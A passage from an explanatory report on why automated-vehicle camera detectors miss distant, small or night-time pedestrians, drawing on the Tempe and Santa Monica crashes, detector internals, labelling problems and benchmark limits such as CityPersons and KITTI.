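Darkness probably contributed. In the video from the system's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, roughly 38 metres away. Radar and lidar provided the earlier detections. Human eyes might have done better than the camera. Four days later, a police officer driving the same SUV at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres. The officer knew that someone would be there, so the test probably overstates how far away an unsuspecting driver would have seen her. Night crossings matter beyond this case,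 because 76% of US pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened in the dark, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians*.

### Santa Monica, 2026: hidden until the last second

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. It was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

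Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a collision with a child who suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV. By Waymo's account, the system detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. The child then stood up and walked to the sidewalk. Waymo also modelled how an attentive human would have handled the same situation, and estimated an impact speed of about 14 mph (23 km/h).

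NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account of a robotaxi hitting a child, based on video from the car and a school security camera. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The child got out of the fifth, went around its front and crossed quickly behind the fourth, a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit the child near the car's front-right headlight. The child reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) cites the Santa Monica police, who said that first responders had reported no injuries. The NTSB's account doesn't give the impact speed or a cause.

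NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened an investigation on 28 January covering about 3,067 vehicles (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency is examining whether the robotaxi was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It will also look at how the system behaves in school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limit, and at what the car did after the impact.

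The child's distance when they appeared can be roughly estimated from Waymo's figures. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph at 7 m/s² takes 3.6 metres. If the system took half a second to react, the child appeared about 7.4 metres ahead, roughly 1.2 seconds before impact. At that distance, a child 1.3 metres tall would be about 360 pixels tall in the example camera's image, too large to count as a small pedestrian.

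The same arithmetic suggests that Waymo's model driver reacted quickly. An impact at 14 mph corresponds to braking at the same rate as the robotaxi, but about 0.3 seconds later. If the robotaxi took half a second to react, the model driver took 0.8 seconds, compared with an average of 1.3 seconds in the crash and near-crash recordings described earlier. The comparison assumes that the human would also have been going 17 mph. NHTSA is asking roughly whether a careful driver would have been going slower.

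The car would probably have stopped before reaching the child if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 when it began to brake. It had slowed to 6 mph when it reached the child and needed only another half metre to stop, and the lower starting speed would have shortened the stop by more than a metre. The limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 12 metres before it, a distance the car would have covered in about two seconds. The NTSB's account doesn't give the car's speed in that zone.

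### Predicting who will cross

The simplest way to predict a pedestrian's path is to measure their speed and direction and assume both stay the same. This would have worked in Tempe. Judging from the lane widths in the NTSB report, the woman covered about 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, an ordinary walking pace of 1.6 m/s.

Measuring a pedestrian's walking speed takes time. Suppose each estimate of a person's position is typically off by 20 centimetres. Two estimates a tenth of a second apart then give a speed with a typical error of about 2.8 m/s, which is larger than the walking speed. With estimates a second apart, the error falls to 0.28 m/s. Discarding past positions was so harmful in Uber's software because each label change made it start this measurement again.

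Prediction software also uses information about the location. Uber's cars followed detailed maps that recorded road markings, kerbs and signs, and the software predicted that pedestrians would cross near crosswalks. An assumption like this, made before there is any evidence about the particular person, is called a prior. It is useful because many people stand near roads without crossing, and a car can't brake for all of them.

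A prior can mislead a system about whether a pedestrian will cross. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people standing at a crosswalk are about to cross, but only 1 in 100 of those standing at the kerb elsewhere. The system observes a movement that is ten times as common among people who are about to cross as among those who are not. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds of crossing by ten. At the crosswalk, the odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91%. Elsewhere, they rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 9%, at which a planner might not brake.

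Distance makes the problem worse because a small figure gives weaker evidence. If the movement is only three times as common among people about to cross, the probability of crossing is 75% at the crosswalk and 3% elsewhere. If the prior probability is zero, no evidence can raise it. Uber's rule wasn't quite that strict, since the software could still predict a crossing from the measured speed of a steadily tracked pedestrian, but the rule left it no other basis for that prediction.

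A low prior probability of someone crossing can be dangerous even when it is accurate. The city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians near the crash site on a day in June 2018, and a nearby concert had probably raised the number. Northbound traffic averaged 16,800 vehicles a day. Most trips past the spot would therefore involve no one crossing, but Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, enough for rare events to occur. The company had prepared its human operators for them with motorised dummies that jaywalked across a closed course. Operators told investigators that they often met jaywalkers on the road.

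A better prior for where people cross would include more than crosswalks. The brick pattern on the Tempe median gave people a reason to walk there, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash. A line of cars outside a school in the morning makes it more likely that a child will appear between them, so the planner can slow down before any child is visible.

People also give signs of what they intend, such as turning their head to check for traffic, but these are hard to see from far away. An adult's head is roughly an eighth of their height. At 100 metres, an adult is 35 pixels tall in the example camera's image, so the head is about 4 pixels tall, and between 1 and 2 in the shrunken image. The movement of the whole body can still be measured over about half a second, as the previous section showed. But if the person is standing still at the kerb, the prediction depends almost entirely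 on the prior for that place.

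## Why do detectors miss pedestrians who cover few pixels?

Before neural networks, pedestrian detectors relied on hand-designed image features. *Detection of pedestrians at far distance* (Bunel, Davoine and Xu, 2016) showed that these features worked poorly for distant people, and that a network learning its own features cut the miss rate by more than 10%. But networks also have weaknesses with small pedestrians, starting with the way they shrink the image.

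### Downsampling

A detection network turns an image into a series of feature maps, which are grids of cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, one per channel, that describes a patch of the image. A map's stride is the number of input pixels between neighbouring cells. Networks halve the grid's width and height several times, which saves computation and lets each cell draw on a larger part of the scene. The detection heads, which output the boxes, usually work on maps of stride 8, 16 and 32, called P3, P4 and P5. Some detectors add a head on the stride-4 map, called P2.

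*A Paired RGB-Thermal Benchmark and the MaxSPD-YOLO Detector* (Rizwan, Khan and Kamran, 2026) uses a pedestrian of 12 × 12 pixels as an example. An upright adult is narrower, about 12 pixels tall and 5 wide at 100 metres in the shrunken image from the earlier example. The table tracks both pedestrians through the network.

| Stride | 12 × 12 pedestrian: cells across | Area in cells | 5 × 12 adult: cells across | Area in cells |
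|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Most of the shrinking happens in strided convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter, typically 3 × 3, over the map and computes a weighted sum at each position. With a stride of 2, it does this only at every second position in each direction, so it produces a quarter as many outputs as an ordinary convolution. Some networks use max pooling instead, which keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block and drops the other three.

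Sunkara and Luo (2022), in *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling*, argue that this downsampling does little harm to large objects, because their neighbouring pixels are nearly the same and the network can skip some. A person 5 pixels wide has no such redundant pixels, and a leg may be only one or two pixels across. A stride-2 filter also samples some rows and columns more often than others, so the detail that remains depends partly on exactly where the leg falls.

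The sums also mix the person with the background. Suppose the adult is 50 grey levels darker than the road behind them. If a stride-32 cell averaged its 32 × 32 patch, the adult would change the cell's value by only 3 levels. Trained filters do better because they can respond to a thin, dark, upright shape but not to the rest of the patch. However, the channels that hold this response also have to encode everything else in the patch.

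Predicting boxes from the early, fine-grained maps can produce too many false alarms. In *Too Far to See?*, Zhang and colleagues found that the first two layers of a standard network responded to too much of the background, while the deepest layers were too coarse to locate distant people. Each cell in an early map draws on only a small window of the image, which may not be enough to tell a leg from a post.

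It is less clear how much discarding detail hurts detection. Sunkara and Luo replaced every strided convolution in YOLOv5, a popular detector, with a step that rearranges values without dropping any. AP-small on COCO rose from 14.1 to 16.0 in the smallest version of the detector, but only from 31.8 to 32.4 in the largest. When Rizwan and colleagues moved the heads of a small detector from P3–P5 to P2–P4, its AP-small on the colour validation images rose from 26.8 to 30.0. Adding the lossless rearranging step lowered it to 29.1. At least in small networks, the coarseness of the final grid seems to matter more than the values lost before it.

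### Errors of two or three pixels

Even when the network responds to a distant person, a box that is a few pixels off can count as a miss. An adult about 146 metres from the full-resolution example camera fits in a box of 10 × 24 pixels. If the detector places that box 2 pixels off both across and down, the predicted and true boxes share 8 × 22 = 176 pixels and together cover 304, so their IoU is 0.58. An error of 3 pixels each way lowers the IoU to 147 / 333 = 0.44, which counts as a miss at the usual 0.5 threshold. For a 50 × 120 box, around an adult 29 metres away, a 2-pixel error each way leaves an IoU of 0.89.

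Label errors use up part of this margin. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, found that many Caltech labels were slightly out of place. The original annotators had drawn boxes in only some frames, and software had interpolated the rest without following the way people bob up and down as they walk. If the label for the 24-pixel adult is 1 pixel off in one direction and the detector's box is 2 pixels off in the other, the benchmark records a miss.

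Small boxes also produce duplicate detections. A detector usually outputs several boxes for each person, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and deletes any others that overlap it by more than a set IoU. Two boxes on the same distant person may be only a few pixels apart and still overlap too little for this step to delete one, so both remain and the second counts as a false positive.

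### Too few examples in training

The same sensitivity does more harm during training, where it also affects what the network learns. Many detectors start from anchors, which are template boxes of fixed sizes placed at every cell. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual rule for labelling them. An anchor becomes a positive example if its IoU with a labelled object is above 0.7, or if it is that object's best match and the IoU is above 0.3. An anchor whose IoU is below 0.3 with every object counts as background.

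If the anchors are exactly the size of the 10 × 24 pedestrian and lie 16 pixels apart, a person midway between them is 8 pixels away from the nearest anchor both horizontally and vertically, which gives an IoU of 0.07. No anchor then becomes a positive example, and training pushes the network to label the patch containing the person as background. With anchors 8 pixels apart, the worst-case IoU is 0.33, just enough for one positive example. For the 50 × 120 pedestrian, with anchors of matching size 16 pixels apart, the worst-case IoU is 0.64.

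Wang, Yang and their co-workers measured the shortage of positive examples on AI-TOD, a set of aerial photographs whose objects average 12.8 pixels in size, about the area of a pedestrian 20 pixels tall. Under the IoU rule, the average object had less than one positive example. They then replaced IoU in the matching step with a measure based on the distance between boxes, which does not drop to zero when the boxes stop overlapping. This change alone raised AP from 11.1 to 16.1. Aerial photographs differ greatly from street views taken from a car, so the size of the gain may not carry over, but a rise that large suggests that the shortage was causing many of the misses.

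Newer detectors often adjust the matching threshold to each object, though many still rely on IoU. According to *MAFE R-CNN* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), detectors that refine their boxes in several stages usually set a fixed threshold by hand for each stage, which filters out more small objects than large ones.

Large objects also dominate the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. In a detector that treats every cell inside a labelled box as a positive example, the 50 × 120 pedestrian covers about 94 cells of a stride-8 map and the 10 × 24 pedestrian fewer than 4, so the larger pedestrian contributes about 25 times as many terms to the loss. Many detectors reduce this imbalance by matching large objects on coarser maps or by capping the number of matches per object.

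Some training sets leave out distant people. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) created *CityPersons*, a set of pedestrian labels for street scenes from 27 cities. To match the standard benchmark rules, they trained their detectors only on people at least 50 pixels tall and no more than 35% hidden. In the example camera's image, that would exclude every adult more than 70 metres away.

### Labels that are wrong or missing

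People also label distant pedestrians less consistently than near ones. Besides the difficulty below 30 pixels described earlier, Dollár and colleagues labeled about 110 of their roughly 2,300 tracked pedestrians "Person?" because the annotators could not be sure what they were looking at.

Many datasets also have "ignore" regions, where an annotator can't tell whether someone is present or can't separate the people in a group. The 5,000 images of *CityPersons* contain 35,016 labelled people and 13,172 ignore regions, some of which mark posters, statues, mannequins and reflections. If training treats these regions as background, it penalises the detector for finding real people inside them. Excluding them from the background examples cut one detector's miss rate on Caltech from 12.7% to 11.4%. The detector still learns nothing from the people in those regions, since they don't count as positive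 examples either.

Cleaner training labels help detectors miss fewer pedestrians. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues relabelled the Caltech data, correcting misplaced boxes, adding missing people and removing false ones. Training the same detector on the new labels instead of the old ones cut its miss rate on the corrected test set from 17.2% to 13.0%. The detector was an older type built from decision trees, which the researchers describe as especially sensitive to label errors, so a neural network might gain less.

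At night, annotators miss people they can't see. Rizwan and colleagues labelled 9,598 colour images from a driving dataset in which each frame also has a separately labelled thermal image. In the night-time training frames, annotators labelled 22,402 road users in the thermal images and 8,838 in the colour images. In 81 frames, all at night, they found nothing to label in the colour image, although the thermal image had five or more labelled boxes. Some of the gap is due to the two cameras' different fields of view.

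People too dark to label can't count as misses, which can make a detector look better at night than it is. YOLO11n, a standard small detector, scored an AP of 44.4 on the night-time colour images and 39.7 on the daytime ones. Missing labels can't fully explain this difference, because the detector also scored higher at night on the thermal images, where darkness does not hide people.

### What the camera loses before the network runs

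Lens blur removes some of the detail of a distant person before the image reaches the network. A lens spreads each point of light over a small spot, and beyond a certain distance the size of the spot no longer changes. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) points out that this blur affects distant objects more because they are smaller in the image. A 3-pixel blur is about a fifth of the width of the adult at 100 metres, who is 14 pixels wide at full resolution, but only 4% of the width at 20 metres.

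Motion blur from the car's rotation works the same way. If the car turns at 5 degrees a second, the example camera's image slides sideways at about 180 pixels a second. A 20-millisecond exposure, which a camera might need in the dark, smears everything by 3.6 pixels, a quarter of the distant adult's width. Blur from the person's walking matters less because it shrinks with distance, as the person's image does.

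Random sensor noise matters more when there are fewer pixels to average it out. Doubling the distance cuts the number of pixels on a person to a quarter, which halves the signal-to-noise ratio for the person as a whole. Video compression also discards fine detail within small blocks, often 8 × 8 pixels, and the adult's head at 100 metres is only half the height of such a block.

Haze lowers contrast exponentially with distance. If V is the visibility, usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, the share left at distance Z is 0.05^(Z/V). With a visibility of 500 metres, a pedestrian keeps 74% of their contrast at 50 metres, 55% at 100 metres and 30% at 200 metres.

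The headlight illumination on a pedestrian drops with the square of the distance, so at 100 metres they receive a quarter of the light they would at 50. Low beams also point slightly downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers. If a lamp is 70 centimetres above the road and the upper edge of its beam drops by 1 centimetre per metre, the beam lights only the lowest 20 centimetres of a person at 50 metres and meets the road at 70. Real low beams reach higher on the kerb side, but someone crossing from the other side gets less light.

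In three hand-picked images from *Nighttime Pedestrian Detection Based on Fore-Background Contrast Learning* (2024), the baseline detector missed a very small pedestrian and another in a dim area, and drew false boxes where the lighting was poor. These images can't show how often such errors happen or how the miss rate changes with distance.

The evidence that blur matters in daylight is weaker. *SS-SFR* (2024) blurred computer-generated driving scenes until the finest pattern that kept half its contrast repeated about every 8 pixels instead of every 4 (0.119 cycles per pixel, down from 0.245). The three detectors tested lost between 0.6% and 1.9% of their performance. These figures average over objects of all sizes, though, and the loss may be larger for distant pedestrians, since a person 5 pixels wide is narrower than one repeat of the 8-pixel pattern. In simulations with traffic signs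 and lights, *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) likewise found that choosing a lens opening for a sharper image did not necessarily improve detection.

Zhang, Benenson and colleagues noticed that small pedestrians in the Caltech video were often blurred, too dark or too bright, and measured size, blur and contrast for each detection. Size predicted low confidence scores, but blur and contrast did not, so they concluded that the difficulty came from the small number of pixels. They tested only one pre-neural detector on daytime video, so the result provides little evidence about detection under headlights or in haze.

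### Poles, leaves and mannequins

A person 20 pixels tall is about 8 pixels wide, with a head 2 or 3 pixels high. Many other things in a street are upright and about that shape. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues sorted the errors of a leading detector by hand, at a threshold giving 0.1 false positives per image, and counted 402 false boxes and 148 missed pedestrians. Most of the false boxes were on background, mainly vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. The researchers suggested that the detector needed to use more of the image above and below each candidate, since a pole that continues upwards for several metres is not a person.

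The number of candidates makes the problem worse. A detector with a 640 × 640 input and heads at strides 8, 16 and 32 scores 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 cells per image. To stay at 0.1 false positives per image, it can wrongly accept only about 1 cell in 84,000. Moving the heads to strides 4, 8 and 16 raises the number of cells to 33,600 and lowers that limit to 1 in 336,000. Most cells contain empty road or sky and are easy to reject, but the finer grid gives the detector more chances to mistake a distant post for a person.

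Detectors tend to give small pedestrians low scores, so lowering the confidence threshold finds more of them, but it also produces more false detections of posts. Requiring a detection to persist for several frames removes false alarms caused by random noise, but it doesn't help much with a signpost, which looks the same in the next frame. More false alarms mean more needless braking, and Uber added its one-second delay because it was worried about this.

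### How well people do at the same size

If people can recognise a pedestrian at a size where detectors fail, the information is in the image and the detector is using it poorly. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues compared detectors with human experts on the Caltech test images. The experts marked pedestrians in single frames shown in random order, so they couldn't use movement. In a sample of images marked twice, the two sets of boxes matched except for one box. When the detectors of the time were set to find about 95% of the pedestrians, they made ten times as many errors as the experts.

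Detectors have improved a great deal since 2016, so the tenfold gap is out of date, but it showed that most of the misses at the time were avoidable. *CityPersons* also reports that doubling the size of the input images cut a detector's miss rate on Caltech from 18.1% to 14.4%. Enlarging an image brings small people closer to the sizes the network is good at, without adding any information.

The comparison is less informative about the smallest pedestrians. Below about 30 pixels, where the Caltech annotators also struggled, some of the information is missing from the image.

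People also get much of their accuracy from the surroundings. In *Exploring Tiny Images*, Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) shrank photographs until the longer side was 32 pixels and asked people to name the objects in them. People couldn't recognise the objects accurately from their appearance alone, but did well when they could see the whole scene. When an object was hidden, they guessed it from the scene about as accurately as from its appearance alone. The test used everyday objects, but a small upright shape on a pavement is likewise easier to identify as a person than the same pixels cut out of the image.

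*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a study by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or shrank pictures step by step until most people could no longer name the object. People's recognition dropped sharply at the last step. According to *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), networks failed to recognise the smallest pictures that people could still recognise, even after training on them. Slight changes of crop that made a network fail changed people's success rate by only 14.5% on average.

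Human performance is not always a useful benchmark, however. In *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), volunteers judged whether two face photographs showed the same person. With 5 pixels between the eyes, the volunteers were right 35% of the time and a leading face-recognition program 26.6%. Both scores are below what guessing would give, so the volunteers' lead means little. Identifying a person also takes far more detail than detecting one. With 5 pixels between the eyes, a 1.7-metre adult would be about 135 pixels tall.

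Guidelines for security cameras are cautious for the same reason. *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025*, a guide to an international standard by the camera maker Axis, lists the detail a human operator needs for each task. Seeing whether something is moving takes 20 pixels per metre, which makes an adult 34 pixels tall and which the guide's example camera provides out to 103 metres. Making out an object's outline and direction takes 40 pixels per metre (68 pixels tall, out to 51 metres), and telling people from vehicles or animals takes 80 (136 pixels tall, out to 26 metres). The Caltech annotators recognised people at less than a quarter of that 136-pixel height, but the standard has to work for a range of cameras, lighting and operators.

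Video also helps people recognize distant pedestrians. When Zhang, Benenson and colleagues corrected the Caltech labels, they let annotators watch the whole recording before deciding whether a distant shape was a person. A detector that processes one frame at a time can't see whether the shape walks.

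## How much worse are detectors at long range?

Early pedestrian detectors almost never found people under 30 pixels tall. In the 2009 tests that introduced the Caltech benchmark, Dollár and colleagues ran seven detectors on the Los Angeles video and scored each size class separately, counting only fully visible people. They repeated the test with sixteen detectors in 2012. None of the detectors were trained on that video, and most were trained on sharp photographs of people. The table gives the lowest miss rate in each class.

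| Pixel height | 2009, at 1 false positive per image | 2012, log-average |
|---|---|---|
| Near (80 or more) | 39% | 22% |
| Medium (30 to 80) | 72% | 77% |
| Far (under 30) | 92% | 95% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the tests differed in more than the miss-rate measure. The 2009 rules deleted every detection outside the size class before matching, so a 78-pixel box around an 82-pixel person counted as a miss. The 2012 rules allowed a 25% margin, which removed most of these artificial misses.

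Detectors that did well on near pedestrians did not always do well on smaller ones. The best detector of near pedestrians in 2012, which used motion between frames, missed 22% of near pedestrians and 80% of medium ones. A detector that relied partly on texture missed 31% and 93%. Dollár and colleagues concluded that motion, texture and body parts are especially useful at high resolution.

Neural networks lowered these miss rates, but they still missed small pedestrians much more often than large ones. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues, who created CityPersons, trained the Faster R-CNN network on Caltech images. It missed 10.3% of people at least 50 pixels tall and 52.0% of those between 30 and 80 pixels. Pretraining it on CityPersons lowered the figures to 9.2% and 48.5%. On KITTI images, the same pretraining cut the miss rate for the 30-to-80-pixel group from 37.8% to 27.1%. The older detectors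 were not trained on Caltech images, which accounts for some of the improvement on that benchmark since 2012.

*Too Far to See?* (2017) reported a miss rate of 41.85% for distant pedestrians, defined as those under 80 pixels, compared with 60.51% for the previous best detector, according to the abstract on the paper index Wizwand.

### What the standard subsets leave out

The usual headline score on Caltech covers the "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall with no more than 35% of the body hidden. Dollár and colleagues introduced this subset because detectors at the time did very badly on smaller or more hidden people. The median labelled box in Caltech is 48 pixels tall, so the height limit alone excludes more than half of them.

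Zhang and colleagues adopted the same limits for CityPersons, and their "small" range is 50 to 75 pixels. KITTI's official page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, defines three difficulty levels and ranks detectors by their results on the moderate level. The table converts each limit into a distance for the example camera at full resolution.

| Test subset | Pixel heights counted | 1.7 m adult counted out to | 1.1 m child counted out to |
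|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech and CityPersons "reasonable" | 50 or more | 70 m | 45 m |
| CityPersons "small" | 50 to 75 | 70 m (from 47 m) | 45 m (from 30 m) |
| KITTI easy | 40 or more | 88 m | 57 m |
| KITTI moderate and hard | 25 or more | 140 m | 91 m |

A headline miss rate on "reasonable" pedestrians therefore doesn't measure how well a detector finds pedestrians 25 pixels tall. It doesn't count false alarms at that size either, because the Caltech rules, with their 25% margin, delete every detection under 40 pixels before scoring the "reasonable" subset. KITTI likewise doesn't penalise false detections below its minimum height. A detector could mistake dozens of distant posts for pedestrians without changing its score, although on a real car those detections could trigger braking.

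KITTI's moderate score can also rise without any improvement on distant people. In *Looking at Pedestrians at Different Scales*, Rajaram, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2016) trained separate models for people of different sizes and raised average precision at the moderate level by 6%, but the significant gains were on large pedestrians.

Some newer datasets contain many people below these limits. *Descriptor* (2026) presents a driving dataset recorded with thermal cameras, in which more than 35% of the labelled people are at most 29 pixels tall. A child one metre tall at 50 metres is 16.5 pixels tall with one of its two sensors and 23.3 with the other, so KITTI's rules would exclude the child in both cases. The paper treats detection at 50 metres as sufficient for a car travelling at 100 km/h, but by the formula used earlier, braking alone at 7 m/s² takes 55 metres.

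Other datasets are less useful for testing range. The 2025 survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* notes that pedestrians in LLVIP, a popular night-time dataset, are medium-sized because of where the cameras stood. It also criticises CityPersons for leaving out some people close to the car while counting distant ones on the sidewalk. CityPersons scoring covers only the 83% of labelled people who are walking, running or standing, and excludes cyclists and people who are sitting.

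### Progress on CityPersons "small"

The 2017 Faster R-CNN baseline missed 25.6% of people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, 7.2% of those between 75 and 100, and 7.9% of those above 100. Size made little difference above 75 pixels, but the miss rate was more than three times as high between 50 and 75. To run faster, this baseline skipped the usual enlargement of the image. That raised its miss rate on the "reasonable" subset by about 2 percentage points, so it was somewhat worse than the best detector of the time.

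Later detectors cut the figure by more than half. The table combines the 2017 results with a public leaderboard, *Autonomous Vehicles on CityPersons*. The leaderboard's first two entries match the figures in the CityPersons paper. Lower scores are better, although the leaderboard's heading indicates the opposite.

| Detector | Year | Miss rate, 50 to 75 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 2017 | 25.6% |
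| Faster R-CNN with scene labels as extra input | 2017 | 22.6% |
| CSP | 2019 | 16% |
| F2DNet | 2022 | 11.3% |
| VLPD | 2023 | 10.9% |
| LSFM | not given | 8.8% |
| Pedestron, with extra training data | 2020 | 8% |
| DIW Loss, with extra training data | not given | 7.36% |

*VLPD* (2023) is the entry that draws most directly on large pretrained models. It builds on CSP and uses a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, to label the surroundings in each picture without extra human labelling, so that the detector can learn to separate people from them. It scores 0.4 points better than F2DNet, but the difference may be due to chance. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained each of four detectors 11 times from different random starting values. On the "reasonable" subset, the best run beat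 the average run by 0.3 to 0.9 points, depending on the detector.

The gap between small pedestrians and the whole "reasonable" subset has also narrowed. In 2017 the baseline missed 25.6% of the small group and 15.4% of the subset, while F2DNet missed 11.3% and 8.7%. But the "small" pedestrians on this benchmark are still fairly large by the standards of highway driving. Feifel and colleagues calculate that an adult 22 metres from the CityPersons camera is about 190 pixels tall. Scaling that figure puts adults in the "small" range at roughly 56 to 84 metres, so the leaderboard provides no evidence of progress at longer distances.

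Newer evaluations don't always report misses by pixel height. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares detectors including F2DNet, CSP and YOLOv12, but it instead breaks down their misses by body pose and by which body parts are hidden.

### Should distant pedestrians count less?

Feifel and colleagues object to the "reasonable" subset for the opposite reason, arguing that it gives too much weight to distant people and can leave out a partly hidden pedestrian directly in front of the car. Their paper was posted in 2025 but has a 2022 copyright date, so the detectors it covers are older than the posting date suggests.

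They propose sorting pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images by visibility and distance. A clearly visible person counts as "foreground" if at least 190 pixels tall and as "background" if smaller. This limit corresponds to the distance an emergency braking system needs to stop a car travelling at 30 km/h, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.3, a processing time of 0.4 seconds, a 2-metre margin, and 4 metres between the car's rear axle and its front. The images contain 348 foreground and 1,269 background pedestrians, and another 932 who are partly hidden by objects, other people or both.

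The proposal also distinguishes "ghosts", detections with no pedestrian nearby, from less harmful false positives, such as a slightly misplaced box or a second box on the same person. The new score measures how many foreground pedestrians the detector misses at a fixed number of ghosts, ignoring other false positives.

This changed how the four detectors compared. On the "reasonable" subset, the best design missed 9.1% of pedestrians on average and the worst missed 11.6%. On foreground pedestrians under the new score, the same two designs missed 1.6% and 1.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. "Reasonable" scores closely followed background scores but predicted foreground scores less well. At a very low confidence threshold, no detector missed more than one of the 348 foreground pedestrians, but even the design with the fewest false alarms produced about one every two images at its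 lowest foreground miss rate.

The case for putting near pedestrians first is strong at 30 km/h but weakens quickly as speed rises. At 100 km/h, the same braking formula gives a distance of 150 metres, at which an adult is about 28 pixels tall in the CityPersons camera. With a dry-road friction coefficient of 0.75, the distance is 71 metres and the adult is 59 pixels tall. The proposal would treat both adults as "background", and the "reasonable" subset would exclude the 28-pixel one. A test for highway driving would need a much lower height limit than either method uses. It would also need to account for where people are, since a distant person on the carriageway matters more than one on the pavement.

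### RISC and coverage of difficult conditions

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) addresses a different problem, that a test set may contain few examples of the conditions that matter most. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, where a "slice" is a set of images that share a difficulty, such as small or distant pedestrians, night, glare, or people close to vehicles.

Under the protocol, engineers list such slices, with suggestions from a language model if they wish, and give each a weight. A slice gets more weight if a miss would be more serious, the condition is more common, people are harder to detect in it, or good average results are more likely to cause overconfidence. Software then scores each image by adding up the weights of its slices and picks the highest-scoring images for close inspection. The final report must state which slices had too few images to support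 a conclusion.

Hüger ran YOLOv8n, a small detector, on 1,000 front-camera images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, shrunk to 640 pixels. Small or distant pedestrians had a weight of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for people near vehicles and 0.19 for night. Of 200 images chosen by risk, 166 (83.0%) were in the small-pedestrian slice, compared with 23.5% under random selection. The detector missed 86.5% of the labelled pedestrians in those 166 images.

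In the main result, 98.5% of the images chosen by risk contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of randomly chosen images. Much of that difference follows from the definition. An image counts only if it belongs to at least one slice, and 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to none, so a random sample would reach only about 37% even if the detector missed someone in every risky image. The method found risky images efficiently, but this result provides little evidence that its weights pick out the worst failures among them.

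The tagging method also misses some failures. The software tags an image as containing small pedestrians only when the detector itself finds one, so an image in which it misses everyone in the distance gets no such tag and may never reach the engineers. This probably helps explain why the detector missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random sample but only 87.3% in the supposedly harder one. Tagging images from human labels or lidar would avoid the problem.

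These miss rates are far above the CityPersons figures, but the tests differ. Hüger used a small network on shrunken images with a fixed confidence threshold, and excluded only people whose labels were marked as unclear. The coverage rule worked as intended for darkness, since only 2 of the 1,000 images were in the night slice and the paper warns against drawing conclusions about night driving from them.

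### Per-frame scores and the first stable detection

All the scores so far treat each image separately. For braking, a more useful measure is the distance at which the system first has a stable detection, meaning enough detections of the same person for the tracker to accept them.

Two detectors with the same miss rate can first get a stable detection at very different distances. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h approaches a pedestrian from 150 metres to 50 metres, recording 30 frames a second, and the tracker needs three detections in a row. Detector A misses the pedestrian in every frame beyond 100 metres and detects them in every frame after that. Detector B has a 50% chance of detecting them in each frame, whatever the distance. Both miss the pedestrian in about half the frames, but detector A first gets a stable detection at about 98 metres, and detector B at about 137 metres on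 average.

If the car needs another second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road, it takes 124 metres to stop. It can usually stop in time with detector B, but never with detector A. Real detectors fall between the two, since they miss more people at long range and tend to miss the same person in frame after frame.

The standard benchmarks can't measure stable detection distance. Dollár and colleagues scored only every 30th frame of the Caltech video, or one frame a second, and CityPersons consists of images sampled far apart. KITTI has a separate tracking test, described in cvlibs' *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*, but it ranks methods by how well they follow people across whole clips and counts only those taller than 25 pixels. A suitable test would need continuous video of approaching pedestrians, including those below the current size limits, with a known distance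 in each frame. It should also report the spread of detection distances, since the average can be good even when the system detects some people only at the last moment.

### Children and adults

At the same distance, children appear smaller in the image than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li et al., 2023), eight detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults across four street-image datasets, which contained 591 labelled children and 19,524 adults. Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that detectors were clearly worse at detecting children.

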